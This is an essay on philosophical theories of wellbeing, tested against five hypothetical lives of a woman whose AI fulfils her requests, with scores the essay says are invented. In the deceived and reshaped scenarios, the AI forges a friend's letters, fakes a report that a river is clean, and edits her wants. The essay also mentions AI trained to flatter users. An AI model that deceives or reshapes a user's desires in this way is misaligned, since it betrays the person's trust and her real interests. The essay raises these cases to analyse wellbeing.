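# How theories of wellbeing judge lives that AI keeps satisfied

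## The satisfied life and the theories that judge it

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean what is good in itself for a person. They disagree about what it consists in. Some say pleasure, some say getting what one wants, and others list goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that benefit people whether or not they care about them. This disagreement has done little harm for most practical purposes. Advanced AI could change that, because a capable enough system could give people whatever they ask for and leave them feeling well, and philosophers who hold different theories would disagree about how well such lives go.

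An AI looks after Joan, a hypothetical woman of fifty-two. On an ordinary Tuesday she wakes without the back pain that troubled her for years, because the AI found a way to repair the disc. She asks for coffee and for news of the river clean-up she pays for, and the news is good. She has a letter from Ada, an old friend the AI traced at her request. Over breakfast she asks why the sky sometimes turns green before hail, and the AI gives an excellent explanation, most of which she will have forgotten by evening. She has lunch with another old friend at a restaurant the AI chose. In the afternoon she opens the novel she has been meaning to write since her twenties and asks what is wrong with the second chapter. Instead of telling her, the AI sends back a faultless version, which she reads with pleasure before closing the file. At dinner she talks to a companion that the AI runs for her, which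 is good company and cannot leave, and she goes to bed content.

This is the served life, in which AI truly grants every request, the person's feelings are positive, and the person does little unaided. Nothing in Joan's day was fake. The disc is sound, the river is cleaner, and Ada wrote the letter. But two of Joan's wants went unmet. She would like to write a good novel by herself and to be loved by someone who is free to leave her. She has stopped asking for either because no servant can provide them. If the AI supplied the novel, she would not have written it, and if it guaranteed someone's affection, that affection would not be free.

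*Deep Utopia*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2024), takes the idea much further, describing a "post-instrumental" condition in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, cites some of the book's examples, including tiny machines that exercise the body during sleep and brain editing that installs new skills and makes study pointless. Bostrom mainly asks what would give such lives meaning. How well they go for the people living them is a separate, older question.

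### What "good for someone" means

Wellbeing is what is good for someone, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses two examples to distinguish it from other kinds of value. A painting by Vermeer may be good without anything being good for the painting. A gift to charity may be morally good, and good for whoever receives it, but whether it makes the giver better off is an open question. *Welfare* (Heathwood, 2010) adds that if some people deserve to fare badly, what makes a wicked man's life worse for him may make the world better.

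It therefore helps to identify why someone recoils from Joan's day. They may think she could have been more use to other people, or that her life isn't one to admire. Either complaint could be right even if Joan is doing very well for herself. Heathwood suggests that some of the disagreement among theorists arises because one side is describing the life in which a person is best off and the other the life most worth choosing.

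The words "in itself" in the definition exclude things that are good only for their effects. Wealth is the standard example, used in Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020). Heathwood says that advice to marry, exercise and keep up with friends may be sound, but that it concerns what causes a life to go well. A full justification of any such advice, Heathwood says, must end in something that is good for a person apart from its effects.

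An obliging AI is valuable to Joan only for what it brings her, so its value depends on which of those things is good for her in itself. If only her feelings are, the river benefits her only through the pleasure she takes in the report, and a false report would have done as well. If the good for her is that the river is clean, a false report would have done her no good at all.

A theory of wellbeing may list which things are good for people, and it may also explain what makes them good. The philosopher Roger Crisp drew this distinction, and Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, compares it to the difference between the Ten Commandments, which list wrong acts, and the divine-command theory, which explains what makes an act wrong. Two people can give the same list but different explanations. In an example from Woodard (2012), in *Classifying theories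 of welfare*, they might agree that pleasure is good for us, while one holds that it is good because we desire it and the other that it is good because Dionysus made it so.

The distinction between what is good for a person and why it is good matters in practice once an AI can change what people want. Suppose everyone agrees that friendship is good for Joan, but an AI removes her wish for friends and she ends up alone. If friendship was good for her only because she wanted it, it no longer has that value, and being alone is no loss to her. If friendship is good for her whether or not she wants it, she is still worse off without friends, even though she no longer minds.

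### Three theories, and mixtures of them

Parfit (1984) sorted theories of wellbeing into three kinds in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, and most later writers have followed him.

Hedonism is the theory that wellbeing consists only in pleasure minus pain. Pleasure here means anything that feels good, including absorption in a problem as well as food and warm baths. The theory doesn't imply indulgence, and Heathwood observes that hedonists tend to recommend intellectual pleasures because they are more reliable and bring no hangovers. Hedonists reason that something can't make my life better or worse if I never feel its effect. To judge Joan's Tuesday, a hedonist needs to know how each hour felt. The friends, the river and the novel matter only through their effect on her feelings.

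According to desire-satisfaction theory, wellbeing consists in having one's desires fulfilled, whether or not one feels or knows it. The name misleads people because a desire is satisfied in this sense when the world comes to be as the person wants it, even without the warm feeling that often follows. Somebody who wants to have climbed Everest does not get what she wants by believing that she has. Heathwood imagines a mountaineer who cares little for pleasure and would gladly give it up to stand on the world's highest peaks. It is hard to believe that her life goes well in proportion to how pleasant it is. A desire theorist would judge Joan's life by what she wants, how strongly she wants it, and how much of it has come about.

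According to objective-list theory, some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Parfit's sample list of goods includes knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities and being a good parent, and his list of bad things includes deception, manipulation and the loss of liberty or dignity. Fletcher proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue as the goods. List theorists can therefore agree with hedonists that pleasure is good for us, but they disagree about the other items. Parfit uses deception to explain how they differ from desire theorists, who think being deceived is bad for me because I do not want it, whereas list theorists think I do not want it because it is bad for me. Objective-list theory has difficulty with people who don't care about the things on the list. Heathwood gives the example of a contented carpenter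 who finds the highest intellectual pursuits hollow and would seem to gain nothing by going through the motions of learning organic chemistry. A list theorist would ask how much Joan understood at breakfast and what she achieved in the afternoon.

On a hybrid theory, something benefits a person only if it meets several conditions, usually that it is worth having and that the person enjoys or wants it. On such a view, Joan's lunch is good for her because friendship is worth having and she enjoys it. The lunch would do her little or no good if it met only one of these conditions.

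Woodard finds this way of dividing the field too narrow, since it doesn't easily fit Wayne Sumner's theory that welfare is authentic happiness, or the view that nothing is good for anyone. He also finds it confusing because it mixes answers to two questions. Hedonism appears to be a claim about which things are good, while desire theories are usually claims about why they are good. Heathwood lists six approaches. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, add a fourth to the usual three: perfectionism, the view that a good life lies in the excellent exercise of human capacities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats perfectionism as one possible explanation of why certain things belong on an objective list.

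Woodard's complaints seem fair, and they matter to anyone who wants a complete account of the subject. But the old division is enough for judging Joan, because each of the three theories depends on a different set of facts about her: her feelings, her wants, or what she actually knows and does.

### Why the theories seldom clash

In ordinary life the choice of theory makes little difference. The Happier Lives Institute notes that someone who is happy, successful, wise and loved does well on every plausible theory. Heathwood thinks we do not need to settle which theory is right to know that disease and malnutrition are bad for people.

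The reason is that the goods tend to come together. Money buys pleasures, gets people many of the things they want, and pays for schooling and free time. Illness hurts, wrecks plans and cuts people off from work and company. Friends are pleasant to be with, nearly everybody wants them, and most lists of goods include them. Effort also links the goods. A woman who wants to play the piano practises, gains a skill and gets pleasure from it. She cannot ordinarily have that pleasure without the practice and the skill. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a similar chain, in which virtues help people reach meaningful goals, and reaching them brings satisfaction and then happiness.

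The things that different theories of wellbeing value already do not always occur together. According to studies that the Happier Lives Institute cites, a high income raises people's satisfaction with their lives more than it raises their mood from moment to moment. Life satisfaction corresponds roughly to how far a life meets a person's overall desires for it, and mood to how pleasant it is, so a desire theorist has somewhat more reason than a hedonist to recommend a pay rise. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that users of AI systems may prefer flattery to truth and quick answers to understanding, so a system trained to satisfy their preferences can work against their wellbeing. How large such differences are in practice is an empirical question, and the Happier Lives Institute describes current knowledge of it as far from complete.

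Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay on how far the future might fall short of its potential, argues that the three theories support similar choices today only because of contingent facts about our world, which a very advanced civilisation could change. Such a civilisation might create some beings who live in bliss without knowledge, friendship or beauty, and others who have every preference satisfied but feel very little.

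A technology that can supply feelings, outcomes and wants one at a time would separate them. At present a person mostly gets the feeling of success by succeeding. If someone can produce the feeling directly, it is no longer evidence of success. Outcomes can be separated from effort in the same way, as they were with Joan's second chapter. Bostrom expects human nature to become "entirely malleable" at technological maturity. A machine meant to close the gap between what Joan wants and what she has could then change either her wants or her circumstances. Changing her wants might be easier. So might changing her beliefs, since a convincing report that a river is clean is easier to produce than a clean river.

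Philosophers have long separated these goods by stipulation, most famously with Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user any experience she likes while she floats in a tank. Bostrom similarly defends looking at extreme futures by likening them to a "philosophical particle accelerator", in which unusual conditions show what our values are made of. Hammerton accepts the point but thinks many readers will still give the problems of a post-human world low priority. Those readers may be right about the more exotic technologies. But Joan's Tuesday involves no brain editing, and a much less capable machine than any in Bostrom's book would face the choice between doing what she asks and merely telling her it is done.

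### A good life and a better one

"Is Joan's life good?" is a question about its level. A level can be below zero, since a person in the most terrible and unending agony has a life that is worse for her than no life at all. "Is it worse than a life she could have had?" is a question about shortfall. Someone who makes the best of a famine may have a low level but no shortfall, while someone with a pleasant life may have a large shortfall if a much better life was open to her.

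Value lost is therefore the gap between a life's score and the score of a specified alternative that the person could have had instead. Joan's life is far better than most lives people have actually led, with their toothache and early deaths, but it may be worse than one in which she wrote the novel. If a critic says that value has been lost, no one can check the claim until the critic specifies the alternative.

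Joan is content, would say so, and regrets nothing, but an argument of Parfit's implies that this cannot settle how good her life is for her, even if only her preferences count. Suppose Parfit is choosing between going to a party and staying at home with *King Lear*, and will never regret whichever he chooses. If the absence of regret showed that the chosen evening was the better one, each evening would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. Parfit therefore also considers the preferences he would have had on the evening he did not choose. If he would be mildly glad of the party and very glad of *Lear*, then *Lear* gives him the better evening. Likewise, another life might have been better for someone who is glad of her own from beginning to end.

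That argument doesn't rely on an objective list, so nobody can dismiss it as a philosopher's taste for literature over parties. It means that Joan's contentment is good evidence, on some theories, of how well her life is going, but rather poor evidence, on any theory, of how far it falls short of what it could have been. Forethought makes the same distinction about whole futures, which could be wonderful in absolute terms and still achieve only a fraction of what was possible. Judging that a life could have been better does not by itself justify interfering with it because, as Fletcher remarks, the fact that something is good for you does not entitle other people to impose it on you.

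### Five lives to compare

To see what each theory implies, it helps to run the same lives through all of them. Here are five versions of Joan.

The first life is the served life described above. In the deceived life, everything seems the same to her, but three of her requests only appear to have been granted. The AI has blocked the pain in her back without repairing the disc. The river is still as dirty as it was. Ada never replied, and the AI writes the letters that seem to come from her.

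In the reshaped life, nobody deceives Joan, but the AI has changed her wants to ones it can easily satisfy. She now has twelve such wants, up from eight, and she no longer cares about the novel or about whether anyone who loves her is free to leave.

The striving life is harder. Joan does much more for herself, some of it badly, and three of her eight ordinary wants go unmet. But she finishes the novel, and it is good. The person she lives with could leave but has not. In the bliss life, Joan has the most intense pleasure anyone can engineer and almost nothing else, and she wants only for the pleasure to continue.

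The numbers below are invented for illustration. Each life lasts 80 years. Pleasure is an average over the whole life, net of pain, out of 10. The four goods run from 0 to 1. The strength of a want is how much she wants the thing, also out of 10.

| Life | Average pleasure | Knowledge | Friendship | Achievement | Autonomy | Wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Served | 7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Eight grantable, strength 5: all fulfilled. Two that no servant can grant, strength 8: both unfulfilled |
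| Deceived | 7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Eight grantable, strength 5: five fulfilled, three only in appearance. Two that no servant can grant, strength 8: both unfulfilled |
| Reshaped | 7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Twelve grantable, strength 5: all fulfilled. The other two are gone |
| Striving | 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Eight grantable, strength 5: five fulfilled, three frustrated. Two that no servant can grant, strength 8: both fulfilled |
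| Bliss | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | One, strength 10: fulfilled |

The served, deceived and reshaped lives are equally pleasant, so that any difference in wellbeing must come from something other than how they feel. The striving life is less pleasant than the served one because, if it were more pleasant, a hedonist and a list theorist would have no disagreement about which is better. The lives are equally long so that length doesn't affect the comparison.

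Other choices hide difficulties. The four goods have separate columns because it is unclear how to add them up. Heathwood reports that some philosophers doubt there is any fact about how much knowledge is worth a given amount of freedom. An average also ignores the order of events, although some people think a life that starts badly and improves is better than one with the same total that gets worse. Comparing the strengths of wants across lives assumes that they share a common scale, which is a large assumption when an AI has greatly changed the person who has the wants.

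In the friendship figures, only something able to leave counts as a friend. Joan's 0.4 in the served life therefore comes from the lunches and Ada's letters, and her dinner companion adds nothing. Anyone who thinks that something that cannot leave can still be a friend would raise the 0.4.

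## Hedonism and a life of positive feeling

Hedonists need only one column of that table, the one for average pleasure.

### Bentham's sum

In the eighteenth century, Jeremy Bentham gave the theory a method of calculation. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, he measures an act's effect on a person by adding up the values of all the pleasures it produces and subtracting the values of all the pains. He lists seven things that affect the value of a pleasure or pain: its intensity, its duration, how certain it is, how soon it will come, its chance of leading to more of the same, its chance of not leading to the opposite, and the number of people it reaches.

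Five of the seven drop out when someone judges a single life from its end. Every pleasure in it has already happened, so none is uncertain or far off. Whatever a pleasure led to has its own place in the sum, and there is only one person to consider. That leaves intensity and duration:

wellbeing = i₁d₁ + i₂d₂ + … + iₙdₙ

Here i is the intensity of an experience, negative if it is painful, and d is how long it lasts. Since the table gives a lifetime average, the sum is that average times 80 years. The served, deceived and reshaped lives each score 7 × 80 = 560, the striving life scores 400, and the bliss life scores 800.

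The three-way tie means that, under hedonism, deception does not make Joan's life worse. Blocking the pain in her back is as good for her as repairing the disc, provided her back never hurts. She may strongly want not to be deceived, but as Parfit points out, a theory based only on states of mind cannot count this desire as frustrated while she believes that nobody is deceiving her. A hedonist can still object to the forged letters because lies tend to come out and hurt people, but the deceived life is defined as one in which the lies never come out. Likewise, Joan loses nothing in the reshaped life if she stops wanting to write a novel and her days feel no worse.

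The other, less familiar result is that Joan's life scores 240 below the bliss life, although people often think of hedonism as the theory most easily satisfied with a life like hers. A hedonist can complain that on her Tuesday the AI brought her coffee, because she asked for it, when it could have made her feel far better. A machine could grant every request perfectly and still leave nearly a third of the available pleasure unproduced. The striving life does worse still, at half the bliss life's score. Forethought makes a similar point about whole civilisations: if only conscious experience matters, a future full of achievement and understanding could be a tremendous waste of resources that might have supported "happiness machines".

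### What the pleasure column measures

All this assumes that someone knows what a score of 7 measures. Bentham tended to treat pleasure as a sensation that could be stronger or weaker, like warmth. Many philosophers have looked for this sensation and failed to find it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what feeling eating hamburgers, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo have in common. Feldman (1997), in *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert*, concludes that if hedonism is the view that only this one uniform feeling is good, then "nothing intrinsically good has ever happened". Roger Crisp replies that red and blue look nothing alike but are both colours, so pleasures might differ just as much and all still be pleasant.

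Another option is Feldman's account, which treats pleasure as an attitude. To take pleasure in something is to be pleased about it, whatever sensations accompany it. *What is Good for Spock?* (2019) defends this view against an objection based on *Star Trek*. The objection is that Spock has few feelings but his life can surely go well or badly, so wellbeing can't consist in pleasure. Defenders answer that this idea of pleasure is too narrow. Feldman includes being glad and being contented with one's life, and Spock may be capable of some of these attitudes.

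Parfit prefers a third account, which he calls preference-hedonism. On this view, pleasures are alike in that people want them while having them, and one experience is better than another if the person, knowing both, prefers it. His extreme case, taken from James Griffin, is Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. Parfit concedes that calling the torment more pleasant would stretch the meaning of the word, but on his account it was still the better state of mind for Freud because Freud preferred it.

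The choice between these accounts can change the ranking. Suppose Joan, in the striving life, is stuck on a chapter at midnight and would not swap the experience for an easy, charming evening. The hour might rate a 3 for felt pleasantness but an 8 for how much she wants to be having it. If enough of her hours are like that to raise her lifetime average above 7, the striving life ranks above the served one, even without counting achievement as a good. It might even rank above the bliss life, if a Joan who knew both would make Freud's choice.

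Preference-hedonism also has the odd implication that an AI that can edit wants could make Joan better off by making her want each experience more strongly while it lasts, even if the experience is otherwise unchanged. This follows because the theory defines pleasure as experience she wants while having it, at least on a simple version that counts only the wants she has at the time. She would gain nothing from the change if pleasure were instead a felt quality.

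All of the accounts rate the served and deceived lives equally. When Joan is pleased that Ada has written, her pleasure is the same attitude whether or not Ada wrote, and she wants the experience just as much either way.

### Contentment is not a high score

Joan went to bed content on Tuesday, but a hedonist may give that little weight because contentment can be faint. Someone who sits in the sun wanting nothing may feel only mildly well. Eighty years at an average of 3 comes to 240, far below the total for the striving life. The served life beats the striving life in Bentham's sum only because the table gives it a 7, and an AI that merely kept people free of complaints would not get them to that level. Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, accuses his opponents of confusing happiness with content. He observes that a creature with a small capacity for enjoyment has the best chance of having it fully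 satisfied.

Telling a researcher that one is satisfied is different again, because it is a judgement. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, suggest that people rate their lives against what they expected, what they feel they deserve and what others around them have. Asking people at random moments of the day is a better way to find out how they feel. Some philosophers think wellbeing consists in being satisfied with one's life, but their view is closer to desire theories than to hedonism. A hedonist can share Forethought's worry that people might engineer themselves to be highly satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances". If the reshaped Joan said she was delighted but felt a steady 3, a hedonist would score her life at 240.

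### How far up pleasure goes

The table caps pleasure at 10, so the served life reaches 70 per cent of the maximum. If the real ceiling is much higher, the loss is much larger. Forethought argues that the best experiences far exceed ordinary ones, citing Bertrand Russell and Dostoevsky. Russell wrote that the ecstasy of love was so great that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of it. Dostoevsky wrote that one could give up ten years for a few seconds of the bliss his epilepsy brought him. Forethought grants that both were probably exaggerating, but adds that the two men had very similar brains and that other kinds of minds might have higher ceilings.

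It also cites a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The figure comes from a small pilot study that Gómez-Emilsson first described in *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* (2019) and later analysed in full with Percy. They paid people $1.75 each on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to recall their three most pleasurable and three most painful experiences. Respondents rated each on a slider from 0 to 10, then wrote down how many times more intense the most intense was than the second most intense. The researchers discarded 13 of the 110 responses as probable bots, and removing ambiguous or inconsistent answers left 77. The median ratio was 2 for both pleasure and pain, so "half or more" is safer than the "over half" in the paper's abstract.

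From this they argue that human feeling varies in intensity at least a hundredfold. If each step down from the top halves the intensity, between six and seven steps cover that range. But they didn't ask about mild experiences, and the gap between a person's two best memories is weak evidence about the gaps lower down. Someone who writes "twice" may mean only "a lot more". The answers were also inconsistent with the slider ratings. For 88 per cent of respondents, the stated ratio between their two best pleasures was larger than the ratio between the two slider positions. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think people use such scales fairly evenly up to 8 or 9 and then squeeze everything extraordinary into the space above that. An equally good explanation is that people are bad at ratios. The Qualia Research Institute, where Gómez-Emilsson works, paid for the study and gave it ethical approval. In the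 researchers' favour, they set aside some of the most dramatic answers and asked for the slider ratings first, which would tend to lower the stated ratios.

Bentham's sum multiplies the intensity of pleasure by years, which makes sense only if intensity has a true zero and equal units. Without these, it is unclear what "twice as intense" means. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose a thought experiment in which someone starts in a neutral state and we add pleasure until they just notice a difference. We count that as one step and continue until they notice no further change. A mind with more steps has more room for pleasure, whatever numerical scale we use. This gives a zero and a unit, but we still have to assume that the ninetieth step is worth as much as the first.

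Even so, suppose they are right that the top of the scale is compressed, and that a 10 in the table should really be 100. The bliss life then scores 8,000, and the served life achieves 7 per cent of what was possible instead of 70 per cent. The order of the lives stays the same. The survey makes it somewhat more credible that peak experiences feel far better than ordinary good days, but it provides no evidence about whether anyone could sustain them for a lifetime.

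### Adaptation and boredom

The usual doubt about a lifetime of pleasure is that people get used to things. Psychologists use the term "hedonic treadmill" for people's tendency to drift back towards their usual level of happiness after a great change for better or worse. If Joan felt a 7 for ten years and then settled at 5, her life would score 420, hardly more than the striving life's 400. Boredom would lower the score further, because it is unpleasant and so is subtracted from the total.

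Gómez-Emilsson and Percy report that the evidence for the hedonic treadmill is contested, and mention connoisseurs of food and wine, whose enjoyment grows with exposure. Proposed explanations for the treadmill include that the brain responds less to a repeated stimulus and that people habitually compare the present with the recent past. Both describe how human beings happen to work, which a sufficiently capable AI might change. Existing drugs already shift the range of feeling in the wrong direction, since some antidepressants blunt people's emotions and common painkillers seem to dull their pleasures. As evidence that it can shift the other way, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy cite ecstatic meditation, including a case study with brain scans. One meditator's experience is far short of eighty years at full intensity, which nobody knows how to produce. But that is a technical obstacle, and a hedonist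 has no reason to want it to remain. To a hedonist, boredom is useful only as a signal that something more pleasant is available, so it would serve no purpose in the bliss life, where nothing more pleasant is available.

### A very long oyster

In Bentham's sum, long duration can make up for low intensity. *Oysters and Experience Machines* (Kraut, 2017) traces a notorious consequence of this to the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, who compared a magnificent human life with that of a creature that has very little consciousness and a very small surplus of pleasure over pain. McTaggart held that the oyster-like creature has the better life if it lives long enough. On the scale used here, an oyster that feels a steady 0.01 overtakes the served life after 56,000 years and the bliss life after 80,000.

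Some people accept this. For those who don't, Kraut gives four ways the reasoning might go wrong. First, an oyster has no idea of itself as lasting through time, so its good moments may never add up to anything. Second, its pleasure might stop being good for it once it has had enough. Third, each day might add less than the one before. If every day is worth half the previous one, the total never reaches twice the value of the first day, however long the oyster lives. The fourth, which is Kraut's own answer, is that goods come in different orders, and enough of a higher good is better than any amount of a lower one. A student who writes a great many C papers does not become better than one who writes a few A papers. Kraut thinks this needs no further explanation, because anyone who has experienced both kinds of good can tell.

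These answers also apply to the bliss life. If Joan's bliss leaves no room for memory or anticipation, then on the first answer she is like a very happy oyster, and the 800 is a total that belongs to nobody. If repeating the same pleasure makes it worth less, the discount should be largest for eighty years of one pleasure. But a strict hedonist can't easily accept either of the middle answers. The pleasure on day ten thousand feels exactly like the pleasure on day one, so if it is worth less, something other than how it feels has made it so.

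Parfit describes a version within one human life, where the choice is between fifty superb years and an endless stretch of barely good ones. He thinks the fifty years are better, and he compares the two lives by asking which the person would prefer as a whole, rather than by adding up the good in each. This avoids the conclusion that a long enough oyster's life would be better than a human one, but the drawback is that preferences about whole lives, rather than the sum of good feeling, then determine which life is better.

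### Marking the life down

Mill thought that hedonists could answer such cases by considering the quality of pleasures as well as their quantity. By his test, one pleasure is higher than another if all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it and would not give it up for any quantity of the other. He was confident that the pleasures of intellect, feeling and imagination would pass this test.

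Suppose that 2 of the 7 points of pleasure in Joan's served life come from higher pleasures, compared with 4 of the 5 in her striving life and none in the bliss life. If higher pleasures count double, the served and striving lives tie. If they count triple, the striving life comes first and the bliss life last. Mill's claim is stronger than any multiplier, because he holds that no quantity of lower pleasure makes up for higher pleasure.

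Mill's test has awkward consequences once AI can produce both kinds of life. Nobody has tried engineered bliss yet, so it has no competent judges, and if everyone who tried it asked to return to it, Mill would have to rank it above Shakespeare. Joan may not be a competent judge either. Mill says that the capacity for nobler feelings is "a very tender plant" that can die just from lack of nourishment, and that people who sink into inferior pleasures have often lost the ability to enjoy any others. The AI did the difficult parts for thirty years, so Joan's preference for the served life might only show what she can still enjoy.

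Whether this is still hedonism depends on why the higher pleasures are worth more. Mill can still hold that only pleasure is good for people, but it is harder for him to hold that its pleasantness is what makes it good, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as part of a complete hedonism. If reading *King Lear* is more pleasant than a hot bath, its intensity should already reflect that, and the striving life's 5 was too low. If reading it is no more pleasant but still worth more, then its nobility, or something like it, has added value. One can hold that nobility makes a pleasure more pleasant, but the encyclopedia notes that it is hard to see how, or why Mill didn't simply say that nobility is good.

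Feldman's later repairs make a pleasure's value depend on what the pleasure is about. In one version, pleasure counts for less if it is taken in something false, and in another, if its object does not deserve it. If 2 of deceived Joan's 7 points come from being pleased about the disc, the river and Ada's letters, and false pleasures count half, her score drops to 480. The reshaped life keeps its 560, because she is pleased about things that are true. The bliss life also keeps its 800, because Joan takes pleasure in sensations she really is having. Feldman needs the condition about desert to lower that score. If a bare sensation deserves only half the pleasure she takes in it, and the pleasures in the other lives are all deserved, the bliss life falls to 400.

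| Life | Simple sum | Higher pleasures tripled | False pleasures halved | Undeserved pleasures halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Served | 560 | 880 | 560 | 560 |
| Deceived | 560 | 880 | 480 | 560 |
| Reshaped | 560 | 880 | 560 | 560 |
| Striving | 400 | 1,040 | 400 | 400 |
| Bliss | 800 | 800 | 800 | 400 |

The weights and shares are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. Each repair works for the life it was designed to address but not for some others, and none of them distinguishes the reshaped life from the served life.

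Feldman maintains that he is still a hedonist, since every item with basic value on his list is a pleasure or a pain. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reviewer of his book *Pleasure and the Good Life* is unpersuaded, objecting that Feldman defines away hedonism's guiding idea instead of defending it. That idea was that a life gets better only by containing more pleasure or less pain. Berkovski goes further in *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism*, arguing that such changes to hedonism, which philosophers proposed in reply to the experience machine, make it indistinguishable from its denial.

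Even if Feldman is right that pleasure is still the only thing on the list of what makes a life good, the critics seem right that his view weakens the reasons for hedonism. Hedonism was attractive because it seemed impossible for something to make Joan's life worse if she never felt its effect. If false pleasures count for less, how well her life goes depends on whether a river is actually clean, and one Joan can have a better life than another who feels exactly the same from birth to death. Someone who finds that plausible has a reason to think that truth matters to wellbeing, and has lost the original reason for thinking that only pleasure does.

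## What the experience machine shows

The best-known argument that a good life takes more than good feelings is *The Experience Machine*, a short passage in Nozick's book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. You pick two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two years. While you are inside, you believe everything is really happening. Everyone else can plug in too, so you don't have to stay out to look after them. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life, and he expects you to refuse.

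Nozick suggests three reasons not to plug in. People want to do certain things, not just to experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but there is no fact about whether someone who has spent years in the tank is brave or cowardly. And many people want to be open to a reality deeper than anything humans can construct, which a programmed world can at best imitate.

### The machine that gets results

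Nozick then imagines two more machines to answer objections to the first. If the objection is about what sort of person the user is in the tank, we can add a transformation machine, which turns him into whoever he would like to be, provided he remains himself. Nozick thinks nobody would use it to become brave and witty and then climb into the tank. If the objection is that the user makes no difference to the world, we can add a result machine, which produces any result in the world that he would have produced, such as a clean river if he would have cleaned one up.

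Joan's served life is much closer to the result machine than to the tank, because the AI really does what she asks. A critic who says she lives in an illusion is describing the deceived life.

Nozick has another objection, which applies to all three machines. He is most disturbed by "their living of our lives for us". He suggests that perhaps people want to live actively, in contact with reality, and no machine can do that for them. He doesn't explain what living one's own life involves, beyond hinting that it has to do with free will.

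The complaint fits some parts of Joan's Tuesday better than others. The result machine produces only what its user would otherwise have brought about himself, so it always takes over from him. Joan's AI also does things she never could have done, such as repairing her disc, and there it took over nothing from her. The complaint fits the second chapter better, because she had written it herself and wanted to know how to improve it. There the AI went further than Nozick's machine, which would have given her the chapter she would eventually have written, with its faults.

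In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick said more about what the experience machine leaves out. People want to explore reality, respond to it and change it, and he thinks this contact with reality is valuable in itself. He says it matters "whether or not we desire it", and that people desire it because it matters. He denies that the machine is defective merely because it leaves this desire unmet, since that would make getting what one wants the standard for judging it.

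This separates Nozick from desire theorists, who can object to the tank only on behalf of people who want more than experiences. Suppose the AI removed every wish Joan had about how things really are. A desire theorist would no longer object to putting her in the tank, but Nozick would object as much as before.

### From a refusal to a verdict

People often state the argument against hedonism like this:

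1. If someone offered them the machine, most people would not plug in.
2. So plugging in would not be best for them.
3. If hedonism is true, plugging in would be best for them.
4. So hedonism is false.

The doubtful step is from 1 to 2, because people might choose not to plug in even if plugging in wouldn't be worse for them. People turn down things that would do them good, such as a visit to the dentist, and they also turn things down for the sake of somebody else.

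One can defend the step as an inference to the best explanation, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* considers the most convincing version of the argument. If contact with reality matters to nearly everyone for its own sake, the most likely reason is that it really is valuable. But the argument then depends on psychology, because any other good explanation of why people refuse the machine weakens it.

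The alternative is to drop the first premise. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, holds that Nozick asks about the choice only to help readers see that a life in the tank isn't the best one for the person in it. On this reading, Nozick doesn't argue for premise 2 but assumes readers will find it obvious, and Bramble reports that even some philosophers sympathetic to hedonism admit that they do. Feldman disagrees about what Nozick meant, pointing out that the 1974 passage never mentions welfare and is about what matters to people. In the 1989 version, however, Nozick does ask whether plugging in would be the very best life, which supports Bramble's reading. Whether or not Nozick intended it, the argument Bramble describes is the better one.

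A few philosophers attack premise 3 instead. Feldman's discount for false pleasures would let him deny that the tank offers the best life, but it has the drawback described earlier. Others take Nozick's remark that plugging in is "a kind of suicide" literally. If the machine has to erase so much memory that the customer doesn't survive, nobody is left to benefit from the pleasure. Bramble answers that somebody could plug you in while you slept, without altering your memories, and this still would not seem best for you.

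### What people say they would do

Nozick never tested the first premise. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the 1974 story to 79 first-year students of marketing and philosophy, and 66 (84 per cent) refused to plug in. He also asked them why, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused were rejecting part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Another tenth found it scary or unnatural, which Weijers attributes to overactive imagination. The encyclopedia fairly objects that artificiality is one of Nozick's own complaints about the machine. But even if we discard both groups of refusals and keep every acceptance, roughly three-quarters of the remaining students refused, so a failure to imagine the case can't be the whole explanation.

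Philosophers answer in much the same way. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 77 per cent of 1,642 respondents said they would not enter the machine and 13 per cent said they would. Of the 967 who answered a question about wellbeing, some of whom gave more than one answer, 53 per cent favoured an objective list, 19 per cent desire satisfaction, and 13 per cent hedonism or a similar view on which only experience counts. A quarter gave some other answer.

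*The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr 2018) reports evidence that philosophers are not immune to the biases of lay people, which is a reason not to treat these as expert judgements. Among those who chose reality in the study, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the others failed in some way to imagine the case as described. One philosopher refused to enter the machine because a girlfriend would be sad. The PhilPapers question also leaves room for such reasons, because it asked whether people would enter, not whether they would be worse off if they did.

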